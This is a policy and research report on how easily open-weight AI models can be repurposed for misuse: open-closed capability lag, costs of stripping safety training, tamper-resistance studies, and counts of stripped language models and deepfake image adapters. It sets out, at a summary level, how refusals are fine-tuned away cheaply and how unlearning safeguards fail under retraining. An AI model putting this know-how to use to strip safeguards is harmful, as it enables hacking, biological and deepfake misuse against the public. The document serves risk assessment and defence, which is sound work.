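Actors who have no adequate substitute for a model when it is released may have one a few months later. The best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, and that lag is how long people have to wait for a comparable model they can download.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. The lag in hacking seems to be somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured it for Epoch AI in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model. The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that an open model from October performed about as well as a closed one from June on three simulated networks. AISI judged that the gap had stayed broadly the same since July.

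| Published | Source | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Hacking | About 4 months in one comparison |

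Moonshot AI didn't publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights until November, so anyone who needed a download waited about five months.

Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single figure for the gap between open and closed models can mislead because it hides which abilities are behind. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old closed models on short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. A reviewer should look for the lag in the ability that worries them.

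A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American government test of hacking ability in July 2026. The top US models averaged 76.2%. Closed models had improved unusually fast that spring, so a model a few months behind them was much less capable.

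People with modest hardware wait longer for a model that matches the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Renting avoids the hardware limit and can be cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

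A reviewer can use the lag to estimate how much earlier a release makes an ability available for download:

months brought forward = current lag − age of the closed models it matches

Suppose open models trail closed ones by six months, and a developer publishes an open model that matches the closed frontier of two months ago. Downloaders get that ability about four months early. If the new model is no better than existing open models, they gain no time. This estimate is only right if the lag is fixed, but the lag depends on what developers choose to publish. If each developer releases a model because it expects someone else to release a similar one soon, together they keep the lag short.

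### Four actors and one hypothetical model

A table of illustrative judgements is enough for a first attempt, though Commey has a formal model of how actors acquire substitutes. The example is a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters that hacks as well as the best closed models of two months ago but writes emails no better than existing open models. Compressed to 4.85 bits per weight, with 20% added for working memory, it needs about 291 GB. This requires four 80 GB server GPUs, which cost about $100,000 in total at early 2025 prices.

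| Actor | Substitute for phishing | Substitute for hacking | What open weights would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone opportunist who only uses chat websites and has under $1,000 | Adequate: kits and stripped models | Poor: nothing as good that they could get past the safeguards | Little at first, but a lot if someone sells cheap access to a stripped copy |
| Five criminals who can build tools around models and have up to $1 million | Adequate | Partial: older open models, or stolen accounts until the host notices | A better model that no host can shut off |
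| Expert hacker who can change weights and has up to $50,000 | Adequate | Partial: their own skill and older open models | Faster work, on rented GPUs |
| State agency with its own laboratories | Adequate | Good: its own staff and tools, and perhaps its own models | Little |

Every actor already has something adequate to use for phishing instead of this model, so phishing gives the developer little reason to withhold it. Hacking is a better reason, and there the five criminals probably gain the most, because they have the money and skill to run the model but can't easily get anything as good. With a lag of four to seven months, an open release would give them this ability two to five months early.

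The opportunist's gain is the hardest to judge because it depends on what other people do with the weights. If removing the model's safeguards and renting it out costs only a few hundred dollars, someone will probably do it within weeks, and the opportunist will gain nearly as much as the criminals. The developer can estimate that cost before the release.

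## Measuring the effort needed to repurpose a model

An estimate of the effort needed to repurpose a model means little unless it specifies the actor, the capability and the release condition. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b show why the capability matters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the model refused a set of questions about creating biological threats but never refused on the hacking tests. Someone would therefore have to remove the refusals before getting its help with biological threats, but might not need to for hacking. Kimi K3 seems to be similar. Shortly before its weights were released, the news site Forkast reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in an evaluation.

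### How the parts combine

To repurpose a downloaded model, someone has to get the weights, remove any safeguards that stand in the way, find a computer that can run the model and build an application around it. The effort and money needed for each step add up, including what it takes to learn an unfamiliar step or hire someone who already knows it. An actor who can do neither can't use that route, however easy the other steps are.

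Some routes also carry a risk of getting caught. The usual way to include a risk in a cost is to multiply its probability by the loss it would cause:

cost of a route = sum of the costs of its steps + (probability of detection × penalty)

The penalty might be the loss of a $20 account or a prison sentence. An actor who has several routes will normally take the cheapest one:

friction = cost of the cheapest route open to the actor

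The table below applies this to a criminal who wants a model that doesn't refuse. The figures are invented, except for the first row's computing cost and hours, which are based on an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot AI model. According to *Kimi K2.5*, an automatically drafted summary of that evaluation, one tester cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% with under $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* gives the same computing cost. Both accounts are second-hand, so the numbers are only a rough guide. The table prices skilled work at $100 an hour and the penalty at $20,000, and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards.

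| Route | Computing | Work | Detection risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a downloaded copy | $500 | 10 hours: $1,000 | 1% × $20,000 = $200 | $1,700 |
| Alter a hosted copy through a fine-tuning service | $20 | 5 hours: $500 | 10% × $20,000 = $2,000 | $2,520 |
| Download a copy that someone else altered | $0 | 1 hour: $100 | 1% × $20,000 = $200 | $300 |

This criminal's friction is $300 if an altered copy is already in circulation and $1,700 if nobody has made one yet. Most of the $1,700 is labour, so studies that report only the computing cost leave out a large part of the friction.

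If the developer offers only hosted fine-tuning, friction rises to $2,520, mostly because of the risk of detection. The computing can cost almost nothing, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, for which Gomes notes that ten training examples were enough. If a stolen account cut the risk of detection to 1%, the hosted route would cost $720, less than altering a downloaded model. The friction created by hosting therefore depends largely on the developer's ability to catch people.

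An actor will take the easiest route to repurposing a model, so making the other routes harder doesn't increase the effort needed. For example, better screening by a fine-tuning service doesn't affect a criminal who can download the weights for free.

The formula assumes that people know their chance of getting caught and treat a 1% chance of losing $20,000 as a $200 cost. But someone frightened of prison would give the risk more weight, and someone reckless would ignore it. Converting skill and time into dollars also takes judgement, so a review should show the separate parts as well as the total.

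### One-time costs and costs for each user

Altering a model is a one-time cost, because the result is a file that other people can copy. Downloading the file and running it are costs that every user pays. The average cost is:

average cost per user = (one-time cost ÷ number of users) + each user's own costs

Suppose someone spends $5,000 modifying a model and shares the result with 1,000 users. The modification costs $5,000 ÷ 1,000 = $5 per user, plus the download. A tester who reported only the $5,000 would overstate the effort most of these users need to get the modified model.

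Someone still has to pay the $5,000 up front. A seller who charges $20 a copy recovers it after 250 sales, while a hobbyist who gives copies away bears the whole cost. A safeguard that doubles the one-time cost to $10,000 adds only $5 to the average cost per user. It protects against casual users only if it deters everyone who would otherwise make a modified copy and share it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about who removes safeguards. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. It distinguishes four groups: ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers with a single server; professional teams; and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. Someone in the last two groups can remove a model's safeguards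 and republish it, and ordinary users can then run it without that skill. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, but this is reassuring only until someone shares a stripped copy, as people did with the Mistral model.

The time and money needed to download and run a model don't shrink in the same way. At 100 megabits per second, gpt-oss-20b takes about 18 minutes to download, while the 2.5-bit copy of Kimi K3 takes over 19 hours and then needs eight server GPUs costing about $256,000. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

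But a seller can spread the hardware cost too, by running the altered model for paying customers. Divided among 1,000 customers, the eight GPUs would cost $256 per customer, before electricity and upkeep. However, a service with 1,000 customers is easier for the police to find than a file on a private computer.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had machine learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss-120b but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the attack, the team retrained a nearly finished version of the model using OpenAI's best internal training methods.

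They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on these requests fell to nearly 0%, and its general abilities stayed about the same. The paper doesn't give a separate cost for this stage, but the Kimi K2.5 figures suggest that such work can cost far less than a million dollars.

The team then tried to make the model better at dangerous tasks. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, some of which a novice probably couldn't have put together. Its scores rose substantially, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could browse. It beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with browsing.

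For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 practice challenges, but any improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Many of the failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with hacking.

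These results show how far one skilled team got with a generous budget, but not the least money someone would have needed to get as far. In biology, a group with $50,000 might have come close, since most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser. To measure friction, OpenAI would have had to repeat the test at several budgets and record which abilities appeared at each.

Wallace and colleagues estimated one kind of effort for hacking, the number of tries the model would need. Their estimate was 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching a downloaded program for flaws can make 367 tries in private. Against a live system, each try might raise an alarm. If each try independently had a 1% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one alarm would be 1 − 0.99³⁶⁷, or about 97%. The risk of detection can therefore depend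 heavily on what the attacker uses the ability for.

Wallace and colleagues also give reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training dataset was fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools and didn't try training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. On the other hand, they didn't fine-tune the competing open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

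Even with these gaps, the test was unusual. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it before release as an attacker would.

### How much retraining a safeguard can withstand

Because OpenAI could train refusals away, developers have looked for safeguards that last longer. One approach is unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a dangerous ability from a model altogether. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives later attempts to train the ability back in. Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps, each a single update to the model's weights after it processes a small batch of examples.

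Developers of these methods often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of methods, even the best withstood only several hundred training steps. Part of the gap may come from the units, because a step can include many examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples. But the outside researchers also had more reason to look for weaknesses than the developers did. The methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which would make it less useful to legitimate users too.

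Several hundred training steps cost very little. In one experiment on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, about 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 GPUs. At that rate, 300 steps would take about half an hour on the same two GPUs and cost about $3, assuming each GPU rents for $3 an hour. Larger models would cost more to train, but a safeguard that fails after 300 steps would probably delay a competent attacker by an afternoon at most.

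### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the 10,000-step experiment. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons, to try to keep the models from learning this material rather than make them forget it after training.

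The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version dropped all of them, about 8% of the main training text. Another version passed some of them to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, so this safeguard would add little work for a developer that is already training a new model.

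O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. The questions are a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and some are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also ran a second test that didn't show the model the choices.

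The researchers then acted as attackers and trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still did poorly on the filtered subject after 10,000 steps, and they resisted the training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid the competing safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

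The attack used two GPUs for 17 hours, which is 34 GPU-hours, or about $100 at the same assumed price. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think good training data would be harder to get. The dataset they used for the attack, together with its related datasets and tests, had cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on something similar. If they are right, data makes up nearly all of the friction. But a suitable dataset only has to be paid for once, because other people can then copy it as easily as they can copy a model.

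A user can also get around filtering with less effort by pasting in a passage that contains the facts the model never learned. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the relevant scientific abstract. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes harmful material, blocked this method, but no model withstood pasted passages combined with retraining. Someone who can find the right passage may not need the model's help, which makes this weakness less serious. Nobody seems to have tested how well a filtered model with a search tool would do on a long and difficult task.

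Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of misuse. It seems to remove precise technical knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training text, but not tendencies such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. A model needs no rare facts to write a phishing email, so a developer worried about phishing would gain little from filtering.

How thoroughly a developer filters training data probably matters too. OpenAI had halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also small and weak by current standards, so their results might not carry over to a frontier model.

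### Models that behave alike can differ in friction

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a model's behaviour at release isn't a reliable measure of the effort needed to repurpose it. Even if a model can't answer dangerous questions, restoring the ability may not take much work.

Researchers took the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model and made a second version with different weights but the same outputs. They then trained both versions on the same biology questions. Across three runs of each, the original took a median of 125 updates to get 60% of the practice questions right, and the altered version took a median of 225. After 293 updates, the original got 60.0% of a separate set of 100 questions right, and the altered version got 42.7%.

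Rosati and colleagues found a bigger difference in a smaller test. They trained a tiny language model to stop recognising two categories of news article, then made a second version with identical outputs. One version needed 280 training updates to recover the ability and the other needed 25, though they ran this comparison only once.

An example with two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's output is:

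output = a × b × input

Suppose a model multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b. In one version, a = 0 and b = 1. In another, both are 0. Both versions output 0 for every input, so nobody could tell them apart by using them. Training either version to repeat its input means making a × b equal 1. Training adjusts each number according to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. In the first version, raising a brings the output closer to the input, so training can reach the answer in a single step. In the second, changing either number alone leaves the output at 0, so training changes neither.

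The second version looks perfectly tamper-resistant against this kind of training, but someone who could edit the numbers directly would only need to set both to 1. A test that tries only one form of attack can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

Rosati and colleagues also argue that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came from how the weights happened to be arranged, rather than from the missing knowledge. The filtered model took 150 updates to reach 60%, while a version with rearranged weights and the same outputs took 125, the same as the unfiltered model. This justifies repeating the *Deep Ignorance* tests on rearranged copies, but the evidence is too narrow to overturn the original result. The new experiment stopped at 293 updates, while the original ran to 10,000, and its three runs differed only in the order of the practice questions. It also used 1,273 questions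 without the screening that had cut the *Deep Ignorance* set to 868, so some of the apparent recovery may be the models learning to guess.

The evidence is much stronger for the narrower finding that two models can give identical answers on release day but need very different amounts of work to misuse. To measure that work, a developer has to attack the weights it plans to release. If it changes the weights after the test, it can't assume the result still holds just because the model behaves the same.

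### What a measured cost can establish

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the effort needed to repurpose a model. If a tester removes a safeguard for $1,500, someone with similar skills needs to spend at most $1,500. But a team that spends $1 million and fails hasn't established a lower bound. It has learned only that the methods it tried didn't work at that price, and a better attacker might succeed for $1,000. Outside testers have quickly defeated most unlearning methods, which shows how easily this can happen.

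Testers who fail to remove a safeguard can still provide useful evidence if they are skilled, tried several methods and had a real incentive to succeed. But their failure to remove it for $1 million does not prove that removing it costs more than $1 million, so release reviewers should accept only the claim that these testers could not do it for that amount.

Results also depend on the budget and on what the testers count as part of it. A team may try twenty settings and report only the cost of the one that worked. The first attacker also has to pay for the failed attempts, but later attackers can copy the successful settings if someone publishes them. A review should therefore give both the total cost and the cost of the successful attempt. It should not use the number of training steps to compare costs across studies, because a step in one study may process several times as much text as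 a step in another. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng et al., 2026) offers a common set of tampering tests, which should make studies easier to compare.

For downloaded weights, friction also tends to fall over time, because people find new ways to repurpose the model and share altered copies, while the old ways mostly keep working. A new method can reduce the minimum effort needed but can't increase it. Later compression can cut the hardware cost, as it did for Kimi K3. Friction can still rise if GPUs become more expensive or hosting sites delete the copies that are easiest to use. The developer of a hosted model can also raise friction by blocking methods it discovers.

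It is unclear how quickly the effort needed to repurpose a model is falling. An early removal of Llama 2's safety training cost under $200, and later work on Kimi K2.5 used under $500 of computing. These figures don't show that the cost rose, because the models and tests differed. A developer would have to repeat the same attack on the same model every few months to see a trend.

### A reporting template

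A friction report should show who could do what, at what cost, and which attacks nobody tried. The template below uses the strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model as an example. Its computing cost assumes a GPU price of $3 an hour.

| Item to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | Someone who can fine-tune a model and rent two server GPUs |
| Capability | Answering questions about weapons-related biology |
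| Release condition | Open download of the full weights |
| Routes tested | Retraining on related scientific text; pasting in relevant passages; both together; several other attacks |
| Routes not tested | More than 10,000 steps; larger or better datasets; rearranged weights |
| Computing | About 34 GPU-hours, or $100 |
| Data | An existing research dataset; making a new one might cost tens of thousands of dollars |
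| Work and skill | Hours not reported; requires experience of training models |
| Attempts | Four retraining runs, using two methods |
| Detection risk | Not measured; probably low on private hardware |
| Result | Retraining alone did not restore the knowledge; retraining with pasted passages produced correct answers |
| What this establishes | An upper bound for the combined route: about $100 of computing, plus data and labour. No lower bound for retraining alone |
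| Cost to the next user | Downloading an altered copy of about 14 GB and running it |
| Date of test | August 2025 |

When reporting the effort needed to repurpose a model, researchers leave the entry for work and skill blank more often than any other, though it may be the largest part of the effort for an amateur. Testers could fill it in by recording their hours and asking someone with the same skills as the potential misuser to attempt the same job. A developer that plans for several types of misuser needs a separate report for each, because the route that takes the least effort may differ.

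The report should also give a date for the next test. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change to the model's training data, post-training, design or available tools, or to how the developer releases it. For open weights, the developer should also repeat the test when someone publishes an attack that takes less effort or a ready-made altered copy of the model.

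## Tracing repurposed models after release

To retest its model when an altered copy appears, a developer first has to find out that the copy exists. It often can, because many people who alter open-weight models publish the results on the sites that host the originals. Each upload has a name and a date, and many also state which model they came from and what they are for. Researchers have used these records to count derivatives, follow copies from site to site and find the applications that run them. The records don't cover copies shared privately or what people do with a model on their own computers.

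### How many stripped language models people publish

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the study that traced the stripped Mistral model to a WormGPT clone, also counted such models across Hugging Face. Its researchers, who work at the AI security company 10a Labs, searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 known prolific producers had published. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and returned 17,727 repositories, pages that hold the files for a model or dataset. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified each repository and discarded 30% as false matches, which left 12,360.

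| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of stripped models | 8,164 |
| Blends of a stripped model with other models | 547 |
| Datasets classed as malicious | 178 |

There are about 2.4 compressed copies per original (8,164 ÷ 3,471), but the number varies a lot. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each. Without that producer, the overall average is 1.9.

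The people who strip models are mostly different from the people who copy the stripped versions. At least 1,055 accounts produced original stripped models, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. The busiest made 2,905 and takes requests from the public. The third-busiest made 364 and seems to have no special interest in stripped models, which are only 6% of the models it converts.

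A stripped model is hard to remove once people have copied it, because the copies sit under separate accounts, in several formats and on more than one download site. If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies stay up until someone finds and deletes them too.

To find applications, Garcia and colleagues searched GitHub by model name, application type and topic. They narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 projects that use or recommend a model stripped of its safeguards. General chatbots made up 37% of these projects, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. They classed 411 projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the safeguards being absent. They classed the other 75% as ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

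The 25% figure is rough because it describes what projects appear to be for, and nobody checked the automated classification against human judgement. Most of the projects look small. Together they have about 11,600 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, or about seven per project.

### Why applications multiplied

Until late 2025, stripping a model took some knowledge of how language models work internally. Then someone released a tool that could do it with a single command. Producers published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months. From November 2025 to early March 2026, they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

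The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of the 338 new originals a month in early 2026. That leaves about 155 a month made by other or unknown methods, well above the earlier total of 89. Some of the 155 may also have come from the tool, because 21% of all originals carried no sign of how they were made.

Developers published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The pace began to pick up in mid-2025, rather than after November 2025 as would be expected if a shortage of stripped models had been holding applications back. Garcia and colleagues link the increase to the growth of a download service that lets a programmer fetch a compressed model and start it with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention this service, while those for 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

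This explanation is plausible because someone building a chatbot needs only one adequate stripped model. Hundreds more add little, but easier installation saves work on every new project. Developers' choice of models also fits this explanation. One family that the download service offers by default is used in 499 applications, or 30% of the total, while only 109 use models from the producer with 192 originals. However, those 109 applications have 4,264 stars, more than a third of all stars, so easy installation may affect how many projects people start more than which ones become popular.

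The evidence rests mostly on timing, so it doesn't prove that easier packaging caused the growth. Open-weight models also improved in 2025, and AI coding assistants made small projects of every kind quicker to write. A useful comparison would be the number of new applications that use ordinary models from the same download service. If that number grew just as fast, the rise in applications using stripped models would be part of a general increase.

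The study also covers only about four months after the new tool appeared, and applications that depend on the extra models may have taken longer than that to build. Its keyword searches found only models and projects whose descriptions used the expected words. If users of the new tool label their models more consistently than earlier producers did, some of the jump in production reflects better labelling. GitHub also returns at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off some of the results in Chinese and Japanese.

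Finally, Garcia and colleagues counted repositories rather than distinct models. A single model in five compressed formats can count five times, and a repository with no users counts as much as one with thousands. Download figures give a better idea of scale. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, found that derivatives of all kinds made up 38% of a month's downloads of text-generation models from Hugging Face. One person's compressed copy of a small Microsoft model had 304,000 downloads that month, compared with 316,000 for Microsoft's own version. If Microsoft had counted only its own page, it would have missed nearly half of the two versions' combined downloads.

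In response to the packaging evidence, a developer could release only full-precision weights, with no compressed version or one-command package. This would probably delay repurposing of a popular model only briefly, since others will package it themselves, as NVIDIA did with Kimi K3. The delay might be longer for an obscure model, but fewer people would want to repurpose it.

### Image models made for prohibited uses

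The records for image models cover more sites and show more of what happens after someone alters a model. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) looked for text-to-image models that their makers advertise for harmful uses, meaning uses that at least one of seven large model-sharing sites prohibits or restricts. They searched those seven sites, and an archive that publishes no content policy, for 99 terms and found 23,947 such models uploaded between October 2022 and May 2026. Like 10a Labs, they used GPT-5 to classify the results, but they also had two experts check a sample of 500. The classifier was right about 90% of the time.

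The total covers a wide range of uses. About 76% of the models offer sexual content or nudity, 38% offer copyrighted characters or other intellectual property, and many offer both. Much of this is legal in many countries, and some of it is fan art. The worst categories are far smaller, with 1,105 models advertising sexual content involving minors and 935 advertising the likeness of a real person. A developer worried about sexual deepfakes of real people would therefore learn little from the total.

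The figure of 935 is almost certainly too low. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined 221,304 items on Civitai, the largest site for sharing image models, and found that 33,804 of them were adapters made to imitate real people. Civitai banned such adapters in May 2025, which explains some of the difference. Another reason is that Wang and colleagues searched for general terms, so they would have missed any adapter whose page gives only a person's name.

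Nearly all of this repurposing depends on adapters, which make up 95% of the models in *Monet*. People also pay for them. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied 4,847 paid requests that Civitai users posted between October 2023 and January 2025, and 62% were for adapters. Requests that involved explicit content paid about $6 on average, though some users arranged further payments that the data don't include. Someone with no technical skill can therefore get a model altered for a few dollars and then share the adapter with anyone.

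Because an adapter needs its base model, each open release of a good image model gives people something new to adapt. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) recorded a sharp rise in deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai in August 2024, the same month a developer released a powerful new base model. This evidence also rests on timing, but the link is more direct than in the 10a Labs study because nobody could have made adapters for that model before it came out.

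Tailoring a model seems to add less harmful ability than one might expect from the number of tailored models. Wang and colleagues gave 34 harmful prompts to 170 tailored models and 18 of the base models they were built on, then had an AI model score the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07. The tailored models averaged 3.42 on the subjects they advertised, or 3.49 when the prompt included the special words their makers recommend. Much of the ability to make harmful images was therefore already in the base models, where the original developer could have addressed it.

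Wang and colleagues found that two companies also offered 3,930 of these models through commercial APIs, and one company offered all but two of them. Customers don't need a graphics card or a download, which largely removes the hardware barrier to using the models. Neither company publishes usage figures for them.

In this way, a model released as an open download has become a hosted service, but the original developer didn't choose the host. That host can still check requests. When Wang and colleagues tested five safety filters on six of the models, the best filter flagged 96% of attempts to make harmful images. The filter most often packaged with open image models flagged only 17%. Every prompt in the test was harmful, so the results don't show how often the filters would block innocent requests.

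The researchers found 1,102 projects on GitHub that include at least one of these image models. Two experts read through the projects and found that 15 (1.4%) were designed for harmful services. This is far below the 25% that 10a Labs reported for stripped language models. The two studies used different definitions, and many image programs support many models without being built around any of them. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to treat 25% as a general rate at which repurposed models end up in malicious software.

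### How developers' choices affect misuse

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can foresee and reduce much of this misuse. Its main evidence comes from image models released in 2022. That April, OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 through a closed service, after filtering explicit images out of its training data. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it at scale to make sexual images of specific people. In August, Stability AI released its first image model with open weights. The model's training data included explicit images, and anyone who downloaded it could switch off its safety filter. Derivatives of that model became common tools for making sexual deepfakes.

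DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's model differed in both access channel and training data, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered more. Stability AI's later models are a better test because they all had open weights. The company filtered explicit images out of the training data for its second version, but seems to have stopped for the next. Kamachee and colleagues counted each model's derivatives on Civitai.

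| Stability AI image model | Released | Explicit training images filtered out | Explicit derivatives | Explicit derivatives for each other derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | August 2022 | No | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Second version | November 2022 | Yes | 186 | 0.20 |
| Successor | July 2023 | Apparently not | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The fall from 37,075 to 186 overstates the effect of filtering, because the ratios imply that other derivatives fell almost as steeply, from about 76,000 to 930. Hardly anyone built on the second version for any purpose. The ratio is a fairer measure, and it fell by more than half.

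Forum posts from the time suggest that people avoided the second version partly because it was bad at generating explicit images. It was also worse at imitating celebrities and artists. Users could keep using the first version, which Stability AI had no way to recall. Filtering made the second model less useful for misuse, but it did much less to reduce misuse overall while an unfiltered substitute was freely available. The company also seems to have lost users because of the filtering, which may be why it changed course.

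Kamachee and colleagues see the same pattern in video. They took the ten families of open-weight video models with the most downloads on Hugging Face in late 2025 and counted how often each was mentioned in explicit and ordinary Reddit forums. Two families accounted for 86% of the mentions in the explicit forums but only 40% in the ordinary ones. On Civitai, one family accounted for 94% of the explicit videos and 91% of the rest, so its lead among explicit videos mostly reflects its general popularity. The counts cover all explicit material, not just nonconsensual material, because the researchers couldn't tell from a search result whether the person shown had consented.

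This concentration means a few developers' decisions could affect most of the misuse. Those developers have published little about what precautions they took. None of the ten reported removing explicit abilities after training, releasing their model in stages, or testing its abilities after fine-tuning. Five mentioned non-consensual sexual images in their licences, which have little force once people have downloaded the weights. The technical report for the most popular family had one sentence about filtering explicit training data, and the model's popularity in explicit forums suggests that the filter was weak. Reviewers should therefore ask how well a filter works, not just whether the developer used one.

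Hosting a model doesn't prevent misuse that the host allows. In November 2025, xAI's hosted video generator, Grok Imagine, appeared less often in explicit forums, relative to its ordinary use, than the leading open models did. Weeks later, people used Grok's image-editing feature to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak rate of 7,751 an hour. Presumably few of these users needed technical skill. Because xAI hosted the model, it could still restrict the feature afterwards, and it partly did.

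### The case for imperfect friction

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards are pointless when capable models without them are already in circulation. They point to online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined people can always find a free copy. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so small obstacles might stop a good share of them. Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early releases shape what comes later, because communities, tools and habits form around whichever models are available first.

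The argument is convincing for opportunistic actors, but the comparison with piracy has limits. Someone who can't find a free copy of a film can pay for a legal one, but someone who wants a sexual deepfake of a classmate has no legal alternative and may search for longer. Piracy enforcement also worked by making copies harder to find, so it is better evidence of what hosting sites and search engines can do than of what safeguards inside a model can do. Stopping a teenager who uses a ready-made application requires action against the application or the sites that supply it.

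### What happens when a host removes models

Removals are the most direct test of whether making misuse harder, without fully preventing it, reduces it. Civitai tightened its rules several times. In August 2024 it banned paid requests for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests on the site afterwards. They don't compare the number of requests before and after the ban, so it may have reduced them without ending them.

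Civitai fully banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from new laws and payment companies. Users organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules prohibited these models, but some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to take them down.

However, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* had counted 33,804 such adapters on Civitai, so only about 15% seem to have reappeared in that move. The two counts come from different sources, and other adapters may survive on different sites or on private computers. Still, if most of the adapters became harder to find, the ban probably deterred some casual users, which is enough to support Kamachee and colleagues' argument.

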